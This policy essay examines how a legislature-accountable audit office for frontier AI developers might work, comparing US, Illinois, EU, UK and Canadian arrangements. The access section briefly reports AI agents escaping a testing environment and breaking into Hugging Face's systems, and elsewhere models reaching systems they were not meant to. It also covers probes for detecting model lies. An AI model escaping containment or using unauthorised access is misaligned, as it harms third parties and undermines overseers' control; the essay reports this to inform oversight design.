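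Drafters who give an auditor both protection from removal and enforcement powers also risk losing whichever they care about more. In *Bowsher*, the court took away the comptroller general's power over budget cuts but left in place his protection from removal by the President. In *Slaughter*, it removed the protection and left the FTC's powers intact. An AI law that combined the two could leave an auditor unable to enforce its findings, or a strong enforcer that the President can dismiss over a finding. Congress can reduce this risk by stating in the law which part should survive if a court rejects the combination. The 1985 deficit law at issue in *Bowsher* had such a fallback clause, and the court followed it.

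Another option is for an auditor protected from dismissal to examine developers and publish the findings, while an ordinary executive agency decides whether to fine them. A President friendly to a developer could tell the agency to do nothing, but the findings would still be public, and legislators could ask why nobody had acted on them. If one office did both jobs under a head the President could dismiss, the findings might never be published.

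An auditor's influence still depends partly on enforcement. In the Gujarat experiment, factories had reason to fear an honest audit because the regulator could cut off their water or electricity. A developer that expected only bad publicity might accept it and change nothing. The experiment did not test audits without a regulator that could act on them, so it can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without one.

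Congress can also limit a President's influence over an executive agency without restricting dismissals. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. Either rule could stop a President's allies from licensing a friendly auditor on their own. The rules would be much less useful when the danger is inaction, since two empty seats could prevent a commission that needs five votes from halting a training run.

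These limits apply to the federal government. State constitutions divide power in their own ways, and many states elect their auditors separately from the governor. A state might therefore be able to give a protected auditor powers that Congress cannot give one, although a federal law could override the state law.

### Wider powers for officers of parliament

Countries with parliamentary governments do not face this choice in the same form. In *Bowsher* the Supreme Court contrasted the United States with Britain. No US officer may sit in Congress, whereas British ministers normally sit in Parliament and depend on its support. Parliament can generally pass a law giving one of its own officers an executive power.

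Since 1866, Britain's Treasury has needed the national auditor's approval to draw money from the government's main account. In the United States, an officer who could block payments this way and whom Congress could remove would invite a challenge under *Bowsher*.

Canada is a closer comparison because one of its officers of Parliament already examines private companies. The Privacy Commissioner, whom both Houses must approve and can ask the government to remove, enforces a privacy law that covers most commercial organisations. The commissioner can summon witnesses, compel documents, enter premises and audit how a company handles personal information, whether or not the company receives public money. In 2023 the commissioner opened an investigation into OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

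The Privacy Commissioner cannot fine companies or give them binding orders under that law, and has to ask a court for an order instead. Canada's Parliament chose this limit, and it has gone further elsewhere. A 2023 law provides for another officer of Parliament, the Commissioner of Official Languages, to impose penalties of up to C$25,000 on some transport companies, including Air Canada, a private airline, for failings such as poor service in French. These penalties are small, but Parliament could presumably authorise large ones for companies that hide dangerous test results.

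Even with these powers, an Australian auditor could not convict and punish a developer, because the constitution reserves federal judicial power for the courts. And since an ordinary law creates the powers, a government with a majority can usually repeal them with another. A US auditor's narrower role has at least some constitutional backing, because *Buckley* and *Slaughter* both leave Congress free to investigate through its own officers.

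A parliament may also have good reasons not to use all of this freedom. Companies may share less with an auditor who can fine them, and they will expect a right of appeal, which would slow the reports down. Licensing also creates a conflict of interest. If an audit office had licensed the private firms that tested a model and the model later caused serious harm, the office would have to investigate its own decision.

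## Who would audit AI developers under current laws and plans, and who would hear the results

Under the main American arrangements of 2026, in force or proposed, an AI developer chooses and usually pays its own auditor, and it can remove sensitive passages from the report before the public reads it. These arrangements differ most in who sees the complete report and what that reader can do about it. In Brussels and London, government offices that answer to the executive test some models themselves.

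### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control, under which each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor check it again, and give the reports to an independent committee of its board. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models being tested had reached systems they were not supposed to.

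The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single way of testing, so each company can pick an auditor and agree with that auditor on what to test.

On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards. That may do no harm if the auditors spend January learning how the companies work, but they will have little to measure the companies against at first.

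Reporting to independent directors is a sensible way to get bad news past managers who might withhold it. But directors have a duty to the company, and outsiders who want to know whether a model is safe depend on them choosing to publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups made a similar complaint about voluntary commitments in a letter to the Senate two weeks before the signing. They wanted mandatory, independent audits, with the government setting the standards.

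### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the companies already give outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. It compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks.

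Comparing METR's staff at Anthropic to bank examiners is a little generous to Anthropic. METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away, and a regulator can act on what they find.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. An assessor may refuse to delay, but one that hopes for a second agreement has some reason to accommodate OpenAI, like an audit head near the end of a renewable term who hopes to be reappointed.

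Financial ties raise a similar concern, because METR receives computing credits from the AI companies it works with, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says that METR, Apollo and Transluce depend on whatever access they can negotiate. METR now works inside two rival companies, which should help it to compare them but also suggests that very few organisations can do this work.

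Even so, these assessors probably see more than a public auditor could demand today. The GAO's usual contract clauses probably would not give it access to research and development records, which METR's staff need most. If a law replaced embedded assessors with a formally independent auditor who had worse access, everyone could easily end up knowing less.

### Illinois from 2028

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The act requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the act's framework rules. The bill's engrossed text, which predates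 the governor's signature, applies the audit requirement to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the developer from paying for a particular result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Factory auditors in Gujarat had the same reason, and Illinois has not adopted the remedies that researchers tested there, such as assigning auditors at random and re-checking their work.

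The weakest part of the law is the reporting line. The developer receives the report and decides what to redact, for permitted reasons that include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. It then has 30 days to publish the rest and send it to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted copy. The developer must explain its redactions, but only as far as it can without defeating their purpose, and the state would have to judge that explanation without seeing the removed text.

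The engrossed bill exempts from public records requests any unredacted audit report that the agency or attorney general holds, so its drafters seem to have expected that the state might sometimes obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit. An auditor general who could read only records that a ministry had redacted would not meet the Mexico Declaration's standards. In Illinois, however, the redactions restrict what the state can read, not what the auditor can.

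### The FRONTIER Act: who is covered

The most detailed federal plan is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It followed a much broader discussion draft that they released in June. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts companies into three tiers, and companies in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

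| Tier | Threshold | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | None required, but must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months | Annual compliance audit |
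| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past 36 months | Annual compliance audit and continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would escape both kinds of outside check. Commerce Department officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which may be a mistake if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

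### The annual compliance audit

The compliance audit closely resembles Illinois's. A large developer hires a third party, which does not need a licence, to check whether the company has substantially followed its own framework. The developer must give the auditor access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but may ban note-taking or insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. A company with a vague framework could pass easily, so the bill also directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks' contents.

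The bill is unclear about who would see the full audit report. One clause gives Commerce and the US attorney general access on request, but only to the redacted version. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send Commerce an unredacted copy. Together, these clauses would probably let Commerce see the full report, while the attorney general, who would have to sue the developer, might see only the redacted version.

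### Licensed verification organizations

For the largest companies, the bill adds independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. To meet that standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon.

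This is a much harder judgement than auditors usually make. Britain's auditor is not allowed to question the merits of government policy, but a verifier would have to decide, for example, whether faster drug discovery justifies a small chance of an engineered pandemic. Competent people will disagree about that, and a developer could look for a verifier whose views it liked.

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill does not require Senate confirmation and gives the post no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The under secretary would write the licensing rules, approve each verifier's methods and check its independence from the AI industry.

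The under secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence in certain cases, including when a model it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems candidly, but it may also encourage them to list many warnings mainly to protect themselves.

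The developer would choose among the licensed verifiers and presumably pay the one it chose. The bill doesn't prevent it from switching to another when the contract ends, although the licensing rules could. The bill's section on compliance audits bans fees that depend on results. Its section on verifiers has no such ban and leaves conflicts of interest to the under secretary's regulations.

The bill's reporting rules are much better. At least every six months, the verifier must send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes before Commerce has seen the original. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is enough. If the verifier later decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days.

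The developer redacts the public version, but Commerce, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general can challenge a redaction. The under secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was proper, and may read the full report to decide. Commerce can also order a new assessment to check an old one. That power resembles the re-checks in Gujarat, although the bill does not specify how often Commerce should use it.

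The audits would depend on the Commerce Department's willingness to license verifiers. The largest developers would not have to hire one until about a year after the department first licensed a verifier able to take on a client. If the department never found an applicant good enough, the requirement would never take effect.

### The 72-hour referral

A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. A company that disobeys an order could owe up to $10 million a day.

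The secretary would not have to act, however, and under the bill nobody else in the federal government, including the President, could restrict a model on this ground. Congress would receive a copy of any emergency order within three days. If the secretary decided not to act on a referral, the bill would not require anyone to tell Congress.

Legislators would probably most want to hear when a licensed expert had warned of an imminent catastrophe and a member of the President's cabinet had disagreed, but they would have no routine way of finding out. State attorneys general could opt in to receive referrals, so an official in Illinois might know about the warning before the committees that wrote the law. A short amendment that sent every referral to those committees in confidence would fix this without giving them any power over the decision.

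### GAO's yearly report on the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act gives GAO, Congress's own auditor, a modest job. Each year GAO would report to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee on the market for verifiers: how many there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are from the AI industry. It would also recommend changes. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this as a lesson from finance, where auditors have sometimes grown too close to the companies they audit.

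GAO would examine the auditors, not the developers. Because it would only inform Congress, it would avoid the constitutional limits on what an officer of Congress may enforce. Its report could also show that a department had failed to license anyone.

The bill does not give GAO any new access to private records. GAO can usually see a federal agency's files, so it could study the verifiers' funding and methods from Commerce's records. It would have much more difficulty establishing whether a particular assessment was correct, and Congress would need to know that if formally independent verifiers were lenient. The report's credibility would also depend on who was running GAO, which the Senate has yet to settle.

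### The bill's prospects

The last action recorded in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach the House floor in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

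That may well be a different bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, and would override only state laws that are less strict. The original would have overridden state audit requirements in general, and the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law as one it would override.

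Three other House members published the outline of a rival plan, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. It would let states adopt stronger rules. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said that it "brings in an outside set of eyes". The announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not specify who would choose or pay the outside reviewers.

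Congress has also not decided which of its members should hear the audit results. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction (Lau and colleagues). Existing committees can read audit reports, but GAO's experience suggests that a report is more likely to matter if a committee is clearly responsible for questioning people about it.

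### Government testers in Brussels and London

The European Union relies more on its own officials. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, and can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine those developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

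A developer therefore cannot choose a more lenient examiner, and the examiner can act on the findings. The weakness is that the office belongs to the European Commission, which also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry. The Commission receives the evaluation results, but members of the European Parliament have to ask for them.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AI developers do not fund it, but its staff need their voluntary agreement to test models. The National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, can examine the institute as it would any other part of the department. It could therefore report on whether the institute spent its money well, but not on whether a developer's model was safe.

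### The arrangements compared

In this table, "inferred" marks answers that follow from how an arrangement works and not from an explicit rule.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the auditor's role | Who receives the report | Who may redact it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Developer | Developer (inferred) | Developer (inferred) | A committee of the developer's board | Developer, if it publishes anything (inferred) |
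| METR at Anthropic (voluntary) | Anthropic | METR gets computing credits from companies it works with | Anthropic (inferred) | Anthropic and the public | Anthropic, narrowly |
| OpenAI's four assessors (voluntary) | OpenAI | Depends on each agreement (inferred) | OpenAI (inferred) | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Illinois audit (from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Developer (inferred) | Developer first, then two state bodies and the public | Developer |
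| FRONTIER Act compliance audit (proposed) | Developer | Developer | Developer (inferred) | Developer first, then Commerce, attorneys general and the public | Developer, though Commerce should get a full copy |
| FRONTIER Act verification (proposed) | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer (inferred) | Developer by switching (inferred), Commerce by revoking the licence | Commerce and the developer at the same time, then the public | Developer, subject to review by Commerce |
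| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission (inferred) |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK taxpayers | UK government, or a developer that withdraws access (inferred) | The institute and the developer, and the public if it publishes | The institute, within its agreements (inferred) |

Developers pick the auditor in six of the eight arrangements. National audit offices would consider that disqualifying, but private companies have long chosen and paid their own financial auditors, with mixed results. The government's access to the report makes a bigger practical difference. In the Illinois audit, the developer controls what the state can read, while under the FRONTIER Act the government gets the original verification report.

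### Private auditors under public supervision

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, argues for private auditors who have deep and secure access to a developer's confidential information, with public bodies supervising them. It grades audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest grade is a short review in which the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

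That scale could make redacted reports more useful, because readers who cannot see the evidence could still learn how thorough the audit was. It would also make it awkward for a company to advertise a quick review as a thorough one.

Private auditors can also pay salaries closer to those of the companies they examine and change their methods without waiting for a new regulation. The *Washington Examiner* piece makes this argument for licensing them instead of just funding a government tester. Researchers can't yet say how much testing is enough to call a model safe, so testers need to develop tests quickly and keep revising them. This need is a good reason to involve several organisations, but a much weaker reason to let the developer choose among them.

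### Competing licensed verifiers

Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, puts more weight on competition. The government would set one public standard, verifiers would compete to find better ways of testing against it, and any whose work failed in practice would lose their licences. Andrew Freedman, its chief executive, says rules fixed in law cannot keep up with the technology, and he wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

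Whether this works depends on what the verifiers compete for. Their customers are the developers, who may want a respected verifier but will probably also want one that is fast, cheap and easy to satisfy, much as Gujarat's factories did.

Fathom relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers careful, but catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are lax. If a careless verifier's clients had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, they would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The Commerce Department would have to catch careless verifiers by repeating their work, which the FRONTIER Act allows but does not require.

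The bill also shields verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would agree to assess a model that might cause billions of dollars of damage. But this shield leaves the licence as almost the only way to hold a verifier accountable for outcomes.

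Fathom itself thinks the bill gives the government too little power to act early, and wants officials to be able to push a company to close gaps in its safety measures before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Public bodies for the riskiest work

An earlier paper, *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and colleagues, uses nine auditing regimes in other industries to assess which auditing work governments should do themselves. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most important safety tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could review management and security and run tests that require only ordinary use of the model. The public bodies might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

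The small number of frontier developers strengthens the case for public testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a different federal plan, argues that with roughly five such companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. If three verifiers shared five clients, each would have only one or two. Losing one could cost a verifier half its income or more, so it might hesitate to report a client's failings.

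A government tester could also lack independence. The plan the institute discusses would let developers release a model if the official evaluator missed a deadline, so an administration could weaken the check by leaving the evaluator short of staff. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, a President could probably dismiss the head of a federal testing agency with enforcement powers. Tech Policy Press also doubts that the existing federal tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is free of industry influence.

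Public testers would probably be best for the few tests that involve weapons or state secrets, where the government has knowledge that no private firm should hold. For other tests, whether the developer can replace an auditor for being strict matters more than whether the auditor is public or private.

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, says that both the large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing, Saxena reports. But they may have different arrangements in mind, because "third party" can mean either a firm that the developer hires and can drop or an examiner that it cannot refuse.

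### A body that only publishes

*Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) proposes a body that would only publish judgements. This kind of body would be the most like a traditional audit office, and in the United States it might also be the easiest to protect from the President if it worked for Congress.

An auditor of AI developers would need to report to people who could act on its judgements. A regulator might use them to decide whom to investigate, and an insurer or a large customer might refuse to deal with a company that had done badly. The auditor would also have to publish early enough to influence these decisions, whereas most audit offices are used to reporting after things have gone wrong.

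### Canada's AI commissioner

The closest debate about a legislature's officer for AI took place in Canada. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. The act would have let the responsible minister order a company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor if the minister had reasonable grounds to think the company had broken the act's main rules. The company would have paid for the audit, and the minister would have received the report. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

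The bill also let the minister designate a senior official of the department as AI and Data Commissioner, to help administer and enforce the act. Critics objected that the commissioner would answer to a minister whose department was also trying to build up Canada's AI industry. Despite the similar title, the commissioner would not have been an officer of Parliament, as the Privacy Commissioner is.

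The government's design had some advantages. A minister must answer questions in the House of Commons about how a law is working, and a department can probably hire specialists and change direction faster than a new independent office. A commissioner who only carried out the minister's policy would not need much independence. But the commissioner might also have had to advise on whether to investigate a company that the minister had recently persuaded to invest in Canada.

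The critics mostly wanted the commissioner to be independent of the minister. Making the commissioner an officer of Parliament would have achieved that, but so would giving the commissioner a fixed term, separate legal powers and protection from dismissal. The stronger reason for a link to Parliament is that its members would hear about problems directly, including any that the minister knew about and had decided to leave alone.

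## What an audit office for AI developers that reports to a legislature would need

No country has a public audit office that examines AI developers and reports to its legislature. Governments, regulators and companies have tried most of the parts separately but not together, so any account of how such an office would work is partly inference.

### Appointment and staff

A legislature could choose the head of the office much as it chooses an auditor general, for a single long term and by a vote that requires support from more than one party. Finding somebody suitable would be harder. Public auditors recruit from a large accounting profession, but very few people know how to test frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employed perhaps a few hundred people on it full-time. Many other experts own shares in the developers,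 and former employees can't easily sell theirs while the companies remain private.

Congress faced a milder version of this problem in 2002, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. The board needed to understand accounting but remain independent of the profession. The law therefore lets only two of its five members be present or former certified accountants, and a chair who is one must have stopped practising at least five years earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, appoints the board. The present chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired in 2019 after forty years at the accounting firm EY (SEC, 2026).

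A five-year gap suits accounting, which changes slowly. Someone who left an AI developer five years ago left about a year before ChatGPT came out, and would have to learn much of the job from the companies. As a compromise, Brundage's team suggests that lead auditors have no direct stake in the company they examine, and that recent employees work under them on narrow technical tasks.

The head of the office may not need to be a machine learning researcher. The hardest decisions would be about what to publish and when, and an experienced auditor or judge could make them if a chief scientist, as hard to dismiss as the head, signed the technical findings. This division of labour is an inference, though Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign them.

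An AI audit office would need a rule that compares its staff's pay with private-sector jobs rather than government ones. Crenshaw's *Statement In Support Of The PCAOB's 2025 Budget*, which she made as an SEC commissioner, points out that the law already does this for PCAOB staff. The office still could not match a developer's salaries and shares. Britain's two-year ban on working for audited bodies would also put off young engineers if it covered all staff. It would probably be enough to apply the ban to the head and the lead auditors, and to take other staff off the audit of any company they are talking to about a job.

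Britain's AI Security Institute, which reports more than 100 technical staff, is some evidence that a public office can recruit people whom AI companies would also want to hire. But the institute can offer its staff early access to the best models because developers voluntarily provide it. A new office would need a legal right to that access before it could attract people able to use it.

### A levy on the developers

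Parliaments mostly pay for their auditors out of taxes, and they could fund an AI audit office the same way. The office would then not depend on developers for money, but developers could lobby every year to cut its budget. Alternatively, the law could require developers to fund the office through a levy.

The PCAOB is the obvious precedent for funding such an office. Its main income is a yearly fee on the companies whose accounts must be audited by firms registered with it. Listed companies with an average US market value above $75 million pay a share, as do larger investment funds and brokers. PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* states that failing to pay violates the law, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't respond by withholding the fee.

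The levy pays only for the supervisor, and listed companies still choose and pay the accounting firms that audit them. The central fund that paid the factories' auditors in Gujarat is closer to what an AI office would need, though its effect apart from the other changes made there is unknown. Brundage and colleagues list levies, insurers and funds run by regulators as alternatives to payment by the audited company, but do not recommend one because the evidence is so thin.

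The cost should be manageable. If the office spent $100 million a year, somewhat more than the £66 million Britain's institute receives, and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $20 million. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even the deepest audits would each cost several million dollars a year.

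Another problem with having five payers is that if one fails or merges with another, the remaining four must pay $25 million each. Charging by computing power would match the fee to the risk, but it would also reward companies for understating their computing power, which the office needs to measure. Charging by revenue is safer because accountants already check it, but a laboratory that sells nothing would pay nothing. A minimum fee for any company that spends more than a set amount on AI would fix that.

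A levy doesn't make an office independent if somebody else sets the amount. The SEC must approve the PCAOB's budget and levy each year. For 2026 it approved a budget of $362.1 million, down 9.4%, and a levy of $306 million, down 18.4%, according to another SEC (2026) announcement. The chair's pay fell by 52%. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* attributes the cuts to pressure from the SEC. The automatic cuts to federal spending also apply to the PCAOB, although companies provide its money. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) puts the amount held back for the year at $20.6 million and releases $22.8 million held back the year before.

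Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, defended the smaller budget by saying that the levy "functions as a tax" on companies. He has a point, because an office that set its own levy would raise the same problem as an audit office that set its own budget. A legislature could address this by fixing the levy formula for five years at a time and letting an all-party commission, like the British one, approve any change. In the United States, the Treasury would probably have to collect the money, because an office of Congress could not safely enforce payment. Both suggestions are inferences.

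### Access to models, internal use and computing records

An auditor of AI developers needs to do experiments as well as read documents. A ministry's accounts are the same whoever reads them, but a model has to be run, and its behaviour depends on the questions, the settings and whether its safeguards are switched on.

Recent voluntary inquiries show how restricted those experiments can be. In 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

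The researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they had planned to spend two days there, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and edited the report. An office with a legal right to enter would have much less reason to worry about that risk.

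How much access the audit office should have depends on what it is looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's size, how far into a model it could see and how many queries it could make. For the last two tasks in the table, the score is the chance that the probe ranks a dishonest answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

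| Audit task | What helped most | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how differently a model treats two groups | More queries and a larger probe | More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger probes. Seeing inside the model cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Catching a developer that passes off the model's answer to a different input | Seeing inside the model | 0.50 from final answers alone. Full access added about 0.19 on average |
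| Catching a language model's lies | Seeing one internal layer | 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without it, 0.92 from 100 with it, 0.98 from 3,000 with it |

A developer that refuses to give auditors access to its model's internals could therefore offer more queries instead. That might be an acceptable substitute in an audit of discrimination, but it would be a very poor one if the auditor suspected the developer of faking answers, because a probe given only final answers did no better than chance.

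These results need some caution. The first two tasks used tiny models built for the experiment. The team tested the lie detectors on four real language models, and the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. More access sometimes made them worse. A law should probably give the office a broad right to ask for access and let its scientists decide case by case which kinds to request, since any list of permitted methods would soon be out of date.

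The office would also need to look beyond released products. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see internal use of models, incident reports, decision records and versions of a model without safeguards. They also propose compute accounting, which means tracking where a company's computing power went in order to find training runs it has not disclosed. The two highest of their four levels of audit are not yet feasible, and an office with a legal right to verify all computing use could not yet fully exercise it.

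Developers can reasonably object that every visitor adds to the risk of theft. Secure rooms and monitored machines reduce that risk, and Brundage and colleagues want the machines set up so that the company cannot watch the tests. Reuters found that the parties had discussed two stricter measures: having company staff observe embedded evaluators, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A public office should refuse both. The first would reveal auditors' methods to the company, and the second would make it harder to compare developers, which is among the best reasons to have a public office.

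### Lessons from auditing government algorithms

National audit offices have some experience of auditing software that makes decisions, mostly inside governments. An early example, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021), reported that the algorithms it examined "were not black boxes", so auditors could follow how they worked. The next audit tested nine algorithms against basic requirements, which the auditors had to write because the government had none. Three passed, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

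Many of the failures were ordinary. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Two had outsourced the work without agreeing who was responsible for what, and one of those could not check for itself whether its software judged passport photographs correctly. A conventional auditor could ask an AI developer similar questions today, such as who can copy the files that make up a model and who approved its release.

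By 2024 the Dutch auditors were mainly trying to find out which AI systems public bodies had. Seventy bodies told them about 433 systems, of which 5% appeared in the public register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024) adds that the bodies had paid little or no attention to the risks of almost half the systems in use. An office for AI developers would probably have to begin with an inventory too, since companies use models internally that outsiders don't know about.

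In EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), twelve audit offices used more than 92 shared questions to assess whether their governments were ready for AI. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts. The work began in May 2024, and the report came out in March 2026. Jorg Petrovič, a member of the European Court of Auditors, argues in its *Euroopa Kontrollikoja infokiri* (2026) that auditors must use AI themselves if they are to examine how others use it.

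None of these audits tested whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, and even specialists find that kind of question hard. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings tested. I think most auditors would agree that a public office is still worth setting up now, and that it should start with records, security and broken promises, then state plainly how confident it is in its findings when it moves on to the models themselves.

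An audit office for AI developers could start as a division of the existing audit office, which already has lawyers, procedures and a reputation. But one wrong judgement about a model could damage that office's reputation in all its other work. A separate office that adopts the existing one's procedures seems safer, though this is a judgement without direct evidence.

### A public report and a secret one

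Most public audits end in a report that anyone can read, but an audit that found a new way to make a model design a pathogen could not be published in full. Brundage and colleagues recommend a redacted version for outsiders and a complete one for the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. Giving legislators the complete version would go further than this, and the best guide to doing so is how parliaments oversee intelligence services.

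Norway's parliament elects a seven-person committee to oversee the country's secret services. Sitting members of parliament can't serve on it. The committee inspects the services' files, but its reports to parliament must be unclassified. If the committee believes parliament needs to see something secret, it says so, and parliament decides what to do. The public therefore learns that a problem exists even when the details stay secret.

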